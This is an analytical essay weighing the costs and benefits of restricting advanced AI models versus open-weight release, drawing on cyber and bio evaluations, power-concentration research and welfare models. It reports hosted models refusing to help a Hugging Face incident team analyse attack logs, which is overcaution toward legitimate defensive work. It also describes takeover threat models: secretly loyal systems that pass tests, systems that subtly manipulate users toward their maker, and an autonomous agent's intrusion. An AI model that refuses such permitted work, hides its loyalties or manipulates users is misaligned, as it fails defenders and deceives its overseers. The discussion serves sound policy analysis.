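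*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If each death is valued at $10 million, that rise of 1.2 percentage points would have an expected cost of more than $200 billion a year if the average epidemic killed more than about 1.7 million people.

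These estimates rest heavily on judgement, because almost no comparable attacks have happened. They also concern what follows when AI reaches a certain level, not the marginal risk of any one release. Righetti's estimate assumes no further safeguards.

### Evidence from cybersecurity

The evidence that AI helps attackers is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), success in cyberattacks rises fairly steadily with a model's general ability, while in biology, models supply a great deal of information but have a small and uncertain effect on the full process. A cyberattack requires no laboratory work, and a model can carry out many of the steps itself.

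In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, first tested a model that could complete expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains AISI had seen. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI then suggested that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models.

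AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack on a well-protected company would be harder. But many organisations are poorly protected, and an attacker can try one after another. Most of the harm belongs under M, since victims can usually restore their systems, but an attack on a power grid or a hospital can also kill people.

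### How far open models trail

Restricting a model prevents misuse only until attackers can get something equally good elsewhere. The most obvious substitute is an open-weight model.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Since January, the best open models had trailed by an average of 8 points on this index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

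In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

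Open models were also cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker open model. Lower prices let an attacker make more attempts.

The true lag may be longer than Epoch's four months. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two, which would make it seven or eight months. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. Later tests by AISI and its American counterpart support that caution. Kimi K3, a newer open model from China, beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

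A short lag before an equally capable open model appears reduces both the harm that restriction prevents and the benefits it withholds. Suppose broad access to a model would bring $200 billion of benefits and $150 billion of expected harm a year. Restricting the model for a year would avoid $150 billion of harm and cost users $200 billion. If an equally capable open model appears after six months, both figures halve, to $75 billion and $100 billion, and restriction is still a net loss. As long as restriction delays attackers and ordinary users equally, the lag affects only the size of the net gain or loss, before counting the expense of running the restriction. The lag therefore matters most when that expense is high.

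Rivals' closed models are also substitutes, and they can arrive sooner. GPT-5.5, for example, came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. If a rival lets anyone use such a model, the first developer achieves little by restricting its own, unless the rival's safeguards work.

### Hosted access and open weights

A developer that hosts its model can watch users and cut them off, but only imperfectly. Finding a flaw in a program is the same task whether the user means to fix it or exploit it, so the developer can't always tell an attacker from a security team. Hosting still lets the developer respond to a danger nobody foresaw.

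Developers of open models give up most of these powers, and training a model to refuse harmful requests is a weak replacement. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. Companies that rent out open models can monitor their customers, but not people who run a copy on their own machines.

Suppose a new model has a one-in-ten chance of enabling an unexpected kind of attack that does $1 billion of damage a month. If the model is hosted and the developer blocks the attack after two months, the expected harm is $200 million. If the weights are public and defences take three years to catch up, the expected harm is $3.6 billion, because the damage continues for eighteen times as long.

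That advantage also depends on whether attackers have a substitute. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model after six months, attackers can switch to it, and the host's quick response prevents only four months of expected harm, or $400 million. If no open model had appeared, the response would have prevented $3.4 billion. The first developer to publish weights at a new level of capability therefore adds far more risk than the second.

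### When a short delay pays

Delaying a model's release by a few months can be worth a lot if somebody uses the time to fix the weaknesses attackers would exploit. Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and giving it to everyone at once would lead to $30 billion of damage. Holding it back for six months would cost ordinary users $10 billion. If nobody fixes the flaws in that time, the same damage happens six months later and the delay has mostly been a waste.

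If defenders have the model during those months and their repairs prevent 60% of the damage, society saves $18 billion and ends up $8 billion better off. If the repairs prevent only 20%, it saves $6 billion and ends up $4 billion worse off. The delay is a net gain if the repairs prevent more than a third of the damage.

AISI describes the open-weight lag as this kind of preparation time. Anthropic tried to use it with Project Glasswing, a restricted release in 2026. But after a flaw is found, someone still has to write and test a repair, and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. A company that updates its software automatically might be safe within days, while a hospital might need years to replace an old scanner.

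Biological defences usually take longer to build. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that the UK had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to speed up work on medicines and vaccines. A single six-month delay would cover only a small part of that work. Delaying every new model by six months would help more, because defenders would always be preparing for abilities that attackers didn't yet have. But users would get every model six months late, and the delay would stop working as soon as an open-weight developer caught up with the leaders.

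## What it costs when only a few have the strongest systems

When a developer holds a model back to give defenders time, it also keeps an ability that almost nobody else has. This may hardly matter for six months, but a bigger or longer lead might give the developer power over everyone else. In society's ledger, P is the harm that wider access would prevent by stopping one group from gaining such power. P is hard to estimate because AI has never put one group so far ahead.

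80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* starts from how widely power is spread today. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Large undertakings also need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something terrible on that scale has to persuade, pay or frighten a workforce, and some of the workers will refuse or talk to a journalist. A group with enough capable AI systems could do the work without those people, and so would not need their consent.

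### How a lead could turn into control

In this argument, one developer gets ahead and keeps its best system to itself. The system helps it earn money, break into computers, persuade people and do research. The money buys more chips, and the research produces a better system.

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its only rival, and by some measure both double their systems' capability every year. The leader then builds a system that speeds up AI research, so that anyone who can use it doubles capability every eight months. If the leader keeps this system in-house, after three years its systems will be four times as capable as the rival's, and the rival, at its own pace, will need two more years to reach that level. If the rival can use the system too, the leader's original six-month lead shrinks to four months.

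Real research may not speed up so smoothly, because it also needs chips and time for experiments. Open models lagged only a little behind closed ones up to mid-2026, which shows no runaway lead, though this comparison leaves out unreleased systems. 80,000 Hours also describes forces that work against concentration: rapid self-improvement might stall and let others catch up, and competition might keep putting better models in consumers' hands.

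*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers an extreme case in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly leads to systems far beyond human ability. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The first project to build it might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a rival. The project could then hand power back, for example by publishing its model's weights, but only if it chose to.

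Forethought calls this speculative. The risk depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how well the project can manage without outside suppliers. A private company is the least likely to end up in charge, because its government has far more force and could take it over. Other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips. These checks might stop a company but leave its government with the same unrivalled system.

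*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone doesn't amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

### How outsiders lose their checks

Some of those means depend on the holder needing other people. A government has a selfish reason to look after its citizens, since healthy, contented people work more, pay more tax and rebel less. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax. Elections would continue, but policy might change too quickly for a vote every few years to have much influence.

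Other checks depend on outsiders understanding what the holder is doing. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex, whose systems advise the American government while most citizens have only limited consumer versions. Apex's systems subtly favour the company, and less advanced models can't detect it. When people ask their own AI advisers about a merger that would benefit Apex, the advisers recommend it. The story shows why outsiders might need systems about as good as the holder's, since a regulator or newspaper with much weaker ones may miss the manipulation. It isn't evidence that anything similar will happen.

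A coup is the most abrupt way to lose these checks. Mature democracies almost never have one, and a would-be dictator normally needs many people to help or at least stand aside. AI could provide that help instead. 80,000 Hours describes several ways this could happen. A government might train military systems to obey its leader over the law. A developer might secretly design its systems to behave normally in tests and later act for a small group. Or somebody with a large lead in hacking might seize or disable many military systems at once.

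Broad access would help more against some of these threats than others. If independent experts can use systems as strong as the developer's, they have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty. Defenders with equally strong systems can find and repair the flaws a hacker would need. But if an army's machines take orders from the president alone, public access makes little difference. Preventing that kind of coup depends on how governments buy and command weapons.

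### One project or several

Some people have proposed merging Western AGI development into a single project closely tied to the US government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with having several projects. It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

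Competing developers have a strong incentive to release better systems sooner and sell them to more people at lower prices. A single project would have no Western rival to keep up with, so it could more easily keep its best systems for itself. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing or notice a secret loyalty. The project would also probably work more closely with the government, since a president can give one project more attention than five. The project and the government would then be less able to restrain each other.

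A government could try to prevent these dangers by limiting the project to training and safety-testing models, and letting many companies adapt them and compete to sell access. It could also bar the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought doubts that such rules would last. A company with competitors has to sell to survive, but a monopoly sells widely only while the policy is in force, and a very powerful project might ignore it.

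### Theft, leaks and racing

More projects mean more places from which someone can steal a model. If each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 23%. Even if a single project attracted more dangerous attacks that doubled its chance of theft to 10%, the overall risk would be less than half as high. If a thief needs only one copy, the project with the weakest security matters most.

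Forethought agrees that a single project's model weights would probably be harder to steal. But a single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it would have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government could also provide strong security to several projects, or require it of them.

Competition can also lead developers to neglect safety for fear of falling behind. Merging the Western projects would remove much of this pressure. Regulation might too, and rivals sometimes examine each other's systems for faults or compete to look responsible. But a merger might prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal the weights, which would worsen the race between the two countries. Forethought expects that a merger would, on net, only slightly reduce the risk of AI itself taking control.

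Whether merging several AI projects into one reduces the total risk depends on how large each risk is to begin with, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that with several projects there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe from stolen or uncontrolled AI and a 3% chance of a lasting dictatorship, and that the two are equally bad. A merger would cut the first risk by a fifth, to 8%, but double the second to 6%. The total would rise from 13% to 14%, so merging would be a mistake. If the chance of catastrophe had started at 30%, the same merger would lower the total from 33% to 30%.

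Forethought accepts that AI takeover or the spread of catastrophic weapons could outweigh the danger from concentrated power. It doubts that they do, but hasn't modelled the comparison. It also says its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, below 10%, is lower than many people's. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept most of its reasoning and still favour a merger.

The number of developers doesn't determine how many people can use the best systems, since one developer could sell to everybody and five could all keep theirs in-house. Each new developer adds another set of weights to steal and another competitor in the race, while a new customer of a hosted service adds neither but does increase the risk of misuse. A few well-guarded developers that all sell hosted access might therefore prevent much of the harm from concentration without letting anyone download the weights, as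 an open release would.

Rules could also limit the leading developer's advantage over its rivals without giving everyone the newest system. Forethought suggests requiring that developer to sell cheap hosted access to models close to its best. The developer could also be required to sell other AI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

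### Sharing the money instead

A few organisations could instead keep the strongest systems and share what they earn. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a Centre for the Governance of AI report, compares three things that rich countries and AI companies could share with the rest of the world: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money.

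For many people, cash has an advantage over access to AI. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, at least a fifth of average monthly income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's population had no reliable internet connection. A family without reliable internet would gain little from a free subscription but could spend cash on what it needed most. Cash also doesn't give anyone direct access to a dangerous system.

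Dennis and colleagues describe several ways to pay it. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold. Governments could tax AI companies and spend more on foreign aid. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, so payments would rise with the industry's profits.

Similar promises have a poor record. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues noted that by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors. In both cases, the people meant to benefit had little power to enforce the promise.

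People without the strongest systems could have even less power after transformative AI. Suppose a company earns $1 trillion a year from a system it keeps to itself, and has promised $100 billion of that to everyone else. At first it depends on outsiders for chips, staff and customers, and would lose $300 billion if they stopped cooperating, so it is better off paying. Later its systems take over most of the work, and it would lose only $40 billion if outsiders stopped cooperating. It would then come out $60 billion ahead by keeping the $100 billion it promised.

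A court could still make the company pay as long as the government was stronger than the company. A legally binding commitment made early is therefore worth much more than a pledge. It offers less protection if the government itself holds the system, and often no court can enforce a promise between countries. Dennis and colleagues call for credible assurances to accompany any commitment but don't specify what those would be.

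Outsiders are best placed to demand such assurances while they can still disrupt a leading AGI project. Forethought warns that countries left out of one might steal its weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack it. Forethought recommends giving these countries major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. The threat gives them some bargaining power, but it also means that narrow access could do serious harm before the holder abuses anyone.

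A supplier can cut off hosted access, just as a payer can stop a payment. Dennis and colleagues worry that countries might rely on foreign AI for their economies and public services, and then face demands to change their policies or lose it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, while almost every other country uses it through services run elsewhere. When export restrictions began in June 2026, businesses using the affected models through the major cloud platforms lost access all at once, and trusted partners then received exemptions. Attackers still had capabilities close to the best, so a country could lose its strongest defensive tools while the threat stayed much the same.

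Access to advanced AI protects people better than money does only if they could keep using AI after a dispute with their supplier. Several independent suppliers in different countries would help, as would open weights and the chips to run them. A subscription to a single company's system gives people hardly more security than a monthly payment from that company, because the company could stop either one.

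Most people might end up powerless even if whoever controls the strongest systems keeps a promise to share the wealth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a future in which a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what the public gets to hear, while voters accept generous handouts and go along with it because they are getting richer.

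### Putting a number on it

The harm enters society's ledger as a small probability multiplied by a lasting loss:

> P = fall in the probability of lasting, harmful control × loss per year × years it lasts

Suppose such control would cost everyone else $2 trillion a year for 20 years, or $40 trillion before discounting. P, the value of reducing the chance of that loss, is $4 billion if a year of broad access lowers the probability by 0.01 percentage points, and $400 billion if it lowers it by a full point. With user benefits of $200 billion a year and expected harm from misuse of $300 billion, broad access would produce a net loss of $96 billion in the first case and a net gain of $300 billion in the second. If the control were permanent, the result would also depend on how one values a loss that never ends.

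Surveys of experts don't narrow this range much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who rated 24 risks over several rounds and saw each other's reasons between rounds. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from centralised power by 2030 above 10%, even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

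That 10% covers more than dictatorship, because the scale also counted more than $100 billion of damage as catastrophic. The experts may well have overestimated the probabilities, too. They gave each of the 24 risks a chance above 5%, which would imply at least a 71% chance of some catastrophe within five years if the risks were independent. The risks overlap heavily, so the implied chance is lower. The scale could, however, understate the harm. Saeri and colleagues grouped lasting authoritarian rule with one million deaths, but suggest it might be closer in severity to 100 million.

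The panel was also judging the whole risk, and a single decision about access may change little of it. If four other developers sell comparable systems, one company's choice to keep its newest model in-house barely affects who holds power. The same choice could matter a great deal if that company were two years ahead, or if a government made every developer restrict access at once. Selling an older model widely may not help much if the developer keeps a far stronger one for itself.

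## Adding up the terms, and what a pure sum leaves out

One decision about access affects society in several ways at once. A developer that withholds a model from attackers also withholds it from hospitals, and both groups then look for an equivalent elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a welfare model that tracks attackers and defenders separately and adds up the results. The model's inputs are illustrative assumptions, so it can't settle whether to release a particular system, but it shows which facts the decision depends on.

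### Four policies and three groups

Commey starts with a developer that already has a model and must choose one of four policies. Under controlled access, the developer hosts the model and admits selected users. Under a defender-first window, chosen defenders get the model early and everyone else gets the weights later. Under the other two, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with default safeguards (such as training the model to refuse harmful requests) or with minimal restrictions. The baseline gives each policy the following values, in arbitrary units of welfare.

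| Policy | Benefits per year | Misuse by opportunists per year | One-off loss because nobody can recall the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Defender-first window | 0.17, then 0.34 | 0.02, then 0.24 | 0.38, on publication |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Three groups use the model. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through middlemen, switch to a foreign model or strip the safeguards from an open one. *Opportunists* have few resources and mostly attack when it is easy, so their number grows as access widens. *Defenders* are the many companies, hospitals and software maintainers that protect their own systems. Commey assumes that defence improves as more defenders take part, because each knows software and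 local conditions that the others don't.

The model covers user benefits (U), defence (D), recoverable misuse (M) and irreversible losses (L). It includes harm from concentrated control (P) only as part of a possible one-off penalty for controlled access, and the baseline sets that penalty at zero. It leaves out the incentive to build later systems.

### Who finds a substitute first

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random delay. A group's chance of finding one in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already searched. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The average delay is one divided by the rate, or 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. The baseline has no separate rate for opportunists, but Commey expects theirs would usually be close to zero.

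To measure how much use each group gets from a capability, Commey adds up the time it has the capability and discounts later years:

> discounted access = *λ* ÷ (*ρ* × (*λ* + *ρ*))

Here *λ* is the rate at which a group finds substitutes, and *ρ* is the discount rate, which is 0.35 in the baseline. A group with access from the start would get 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.86 discounted years. Adversaries get 0.95 ÷ (0.35 × 1.30), or 2.09, and defenders get 0.70 ÷ (0.35 × 1.05), or 1.90. The number of discounted years rises with *λ*, so under restriction adversaries get longer use of a capability than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster.

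Immediate release would raise both figures to 2.86, adding 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. Opportunists would gain nearly 2.86, which weakens the case for release that rests on defenders' larger gain. Adversaries may also get more out of the model than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so release adds more to their expected capability after a year (0.68, against 0.61 for defenders).

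Whether release is better depends on both the speed of substitution and the other effects of release. Commey derives a threshold for a simple case in which harm rises in proportion to capability. Suppose sophisticated adversaries would do 100 units of harm with immediate access, and the other effects of release add up to a net gain of 40. If adversaries could never find a substitute, release would leave society 60 units worse off. If they can find one, a fraction *λ* ÷ (*λ* + *ρ*) of the 100 units happens under restriction too. Release and restriction come out equal when that fraction is 60%, which requires a *λ* of 0.525, or an average search of 1.9 years. Release is better if adversaries find a substitute faster than that on average. But if the other effects of release add up to a net loss, release is worse however fast adversaries are.

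Public substitutes narrow the gap in access between adversaries and defenders, because both can download them. The rates for separate routes add, so if an equally good open model would appear after six months on average, both baseline rates rise by 2 per year. Discounted access is then 2.55 for adversaries and 2.53 for defenders, assuming defenders can get the open model running just as quickly.

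### Whether chosen defenders are ready in time

A defender-first window creates a head start only if the chosen defenders finish installing their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. Commey gives this work its own rate, *μ*. The probability density for defenders finishing at time *t* is *μ*e^(−*μt*), and the chance that adversaries are still without a substitute at that time is e^(−*λt*). Multiplying the two and adding up over a window of length *τ* gives:

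> chance of a head start = *μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would finish first with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In the baseline, *μ* is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. A six-month window gives a 60% chance of a head start, a one-year window 70%, and Commey's best window of 1.72 years 72%. If defenders are slow (*μ* = 0.5) and adversaries fast (*λ* = 4), a one-year window gives only an 11% chance, and even an endless one would barely improve on that. Announcing a long window therefore doesn't show that the window will protect anyone.

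The best window is as long as 1.72 years because delay also postpones other harms. At the start of the window, each further year avoids about 0.21 units of misuse by opportunists, and putting off the loss from unrecallable weights adds another 0.13. But users lose 0.17 in benefits, and the delay itself subtracts another 0.10. Waiting is therefore slightly worthwhile even before counting its effect on the contest between adversaries and defenders. Commey cautions against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, since the model allows no window longer than two years.

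### Which policy comes out ahead

At the baseline, the defender-first window scores −1.07, safeguarded open weights −1.11, controlled access −1.46 and minimally restricted weights −1.96. Only the differences between these scores are meaningful, and the best two differ by just 0.04.

Commey then varied thirteen inputs at once, using 2,048 combinations spread evenly over chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Controlled access did much better in some parts of the ranges than in others.

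| Input | Share won by controlled access in the lowest quarter of the range | Share in the highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by opportunists | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Adversaries' speed relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-off loss from controlled access itself | 25.8% | 12.7% |

In these results, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the size of the ordinary benefits made more difference than how long withholding a model delays attackers, which is the usual focus of arguments about withholding. The value of having many independent defenders also mattered a lot. The share won by safeguarded open weights rose from 26.8% in the lowest quarter of that value's range to 60.4% in the highest.

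Each of these percentages is the share of tested combinations in which a policy comes out best, not the probability that the policy is right, and it depends on the ranges Commey chose to test. Suppose controlled access is best whenever misuse exceeds 1. It will then come out best a fifth of the time if an analyst tests values evenly from 0 to 1.25, and half the time if the range is 0 to 2. Commey checked for this effect and found it. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, nearly matching safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

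Some inputs stayed fixed throughout, including the discount rate of 35%, which is ten times the British government's 3.5%. A rate that high might suit a model that soon goes out of date, but it makes short delays look important. At the baseline rates of substitution, restriction leaves sophisticated adversaries with 73% of the discounted use they would get from immediate release. With a 3.5% discount rate, that share would be 96%, so a delay of about a year would matter much less and permanent effects would matter much more.

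### The missing policy

Most users of advanced AI rely on hosted services open to anyone who pays or registers, but none of Commey's four policies matches that kind of access. Controlled access has a defensive reach of only 0.18, compared with 1 for open weights, so it is closer to vetted access than to these services. The comparison is therefore between narrow hosting and open weights. It leaves out broad hosting, which might allow wide use while letting the provider monitor users and withdraw the model.

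Commey's baseline numbers allow a rough estimate of what this leaves out. If broad hosted access avoided the 0.38 loss from weights that nobody can recall but otherwise matched safeguarded open weights, it would score −0.73, well above all four policies. It would still score higher than the defender-first window if its yearly benefits were a third lower, at 0.23 instead of 0.34, or if hosting added a one-off loss of up to 0.33.

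Hosting probably has some such drawbacks. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Its response team asked leading hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey recounts that the models refused because the material contained real attack commands, and that the team finished the analysis with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The incident shows why a defender might want a fallback that no supplier can block, though not how often such refusals happen. A developer could provide that fallback by giving the weights to a vetted group, without publishing them to everyone.

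### Whose gains count for more

The totals so far count a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. But an extra $100 a year matters much more to someone who earns $2,000 than to someone who earns $50,000. Economists often represent this with log utility, which assumes that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. The $100 then adds ln(2,100 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.049, to the poorer person's well-being and ln(50,100 ÷ 50,000), or about 0.002, to the richer person's, so the poorer person gains about 24 times as much.

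Suppose a developer has enough chips to serve either one million people with incomes of $50,000, who would each gain $100, or ten million people with incomes of $2,000, who would each gain $5. If all dollars count equally, serving the richer group is better, by $100 million to $50 million, but if well-being rises with the logarithm of income, serving the poorer group is better, by about 25,000 units of well-being to 2,000.

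The price of access no longer cancels out either. When a customer on $25,000 pays $10 more to a shareholder on $250,000, the customer's loss counts ten times as much as the shareholder's gain. A high price therefore makes society worse off even if nobody stops buying. Businesses might also save billions by switching to open models. Those savings are mostly a transfer, but they would count as a gain if the people who ended up with them were poorer than the closed developers' shareholders.

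These weights strengthen the case for broad access at low prices if poor people can use the system. They also apply to harm. A fraud that takes $100 from someone on $2,000 counts about 25 times as much as one that takes $100 from someone on $50,000, and a hospital in a poor country may be less able to recover from a cyberattack. If a model's users are mostly rich and the victims of its misuse are mostly poor, the weights strengthen the case for restricting access.

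A common reply is that society should choose whatever produces the most money and then redistribute it, but this works only if the redistribution happens. In the example, the developer could serve the richer group, which could then pay $60 million of its $100 million gain to the poorer group. Both groups would be better off than if the developer had served the poorer one. However, rich countries and AI companies have often failed to keep similar promises. If payment is unlikely, the analyst should compare the outcomes without it.

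Critics also object that the weights depend heavily on an assumption nobody can test directly. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square of income, a dollar to the poorer person would count 625 times as much, instead of 25. But leaving the weights out is also a choice, because it counts every dollar equally. An analyst who discounts future people's gains because they will probably be richer needs a reason to ignore the much larger differences in income between people alive today.

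### When the worst case decides the total

Expected harm can depend almost entirely on events that nobody has seen. Suppose broad access adds a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people, along with smaller chances of larger disasters. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster a hundred times less likely, the distribution of deaths has a *thin tail*, and if it makes a disaster only three times less likely, the distribution has a *fat tail*.

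| Deaths in the disaster | Expected deaths a year, thin tail | Expected deaths a year, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 333 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1,111 |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 3,704 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 12,346 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 41,152 |
| **Total** | **111** | **58,746** |

At $10 million a death, the expected deaths cost about $1 billion a year with the thin tail and nearly $600 billion a year with the fat tail. With the thin tail, the smallest disaster accounts for 90% of the expected deaths. With the fat tail, the largest disaster accounts for 70%, although its yearly chance is only about 1 in 24,000.

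No record is long enough to show whether the tail is thin or fat. Even if an analyst is 90% sure that it is thin, the expected number of deaths is still about 6,000 a year, and the 10% chance of a fat tail accounts for 98% of that number. So uncertainty about the shape of the tail has much the same effect as a fat tail. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, made this argument for disasters whose possible damage nobody can confidently put an upper bound on. New evidence doesn't remove the effect, because it contains little information about the extremes.

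Weitzman took the argument further in what he called the Dismal Theorem. As a disaster leaves people poorer, each remaining dollar becomes more valuable to them. If that value rises fast enough, and the probability of a disaster falls slowly enough as its severity increases, the expected loss is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk slightly.

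Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but found that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. Nordhaus explained in later work that it requires both a fat tail and strong risk aversion. In a cost-benefit analysis with a fixed value per death, the loss can't be infinite, because a disaster can't kill more people than are alive. The total still depends heavily on the largest death toll the analyst includes. Ending the fat-tail column at 100 million deaths instead of a billion would cut expected deaths from 58,746 to 17,594.

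Commey reduces the problem to a single number, the one-off loss from publishing weights. If that loss rose from 0.38 to 1.2 and nothing else changed, controlled access would become the best of the four policies. Broad hosted access would still score about −0.73, because the developer can withdraw the model. Withdrawal would offer less protection if the worst disaster could happen in the first few days, before anyone noticed the danger.

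Fat tails therefore count most against publishing the weights of a model that might enable mass killing. They don't always favour restriction, because concentrated control also has a terrible worst case. Counting extreme outcomes on only one side largely decides the answer in advance. Restriction could also weaken defences against natural disasters. For example, keeping a strong model from vaccine researchers could leave the world more exposed to a severe pandemic.

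### The value of waiting

A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can also wait and find out. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied similar decisions, such as whether to build on wild land. Because building can't be undone, waiting keeps both options open. The value of being able to use later information is called *quasi-option value*.

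Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. There is an 80% chance that the model is safe, in which case publishing would bring $100 billion in benefits, $20 billion of them in the first year. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing would cause $200 billion in losses.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.8 × $100 billion − 0.2 × $200 billion | $40 billion |
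| Never publish | | $0 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, then decide | 0.8 × $80 billion | $64 billion |

Publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting is worth $24 billion more, and this difference is the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, states the rule that an irreversible step must be better than waiting, which is a harder test than being better than permanent refusal. Waiting can still be a mistake if the developer learns too little during the year. Here, the developer would have to catch at least 40% of dangerous models for the delay to be worthwhile.

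Under this argument, irreversibility lowers the net benefit of acting now, but the remaining benefit may still be large enough to justify acting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed the argument forbids irreversible actions. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value mattered less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

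*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the idea to a whole economy. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so society should adopt the technology in the least risky industries first and extend it to others as confidence grows.

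Their illustration starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen and assumes that, if it does, it will come after 20 years on average. Damage would be one to five times an affected industry's output, and half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The chance of a disaster would fall to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The best plan would take about 40 years to bring the technology to every industry if it raised annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raised growth by 1.8 points.

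In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly when damage exceeds output, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of the total benefit. For industries where damage would be small, faster growth makes it best to adopt sooner.

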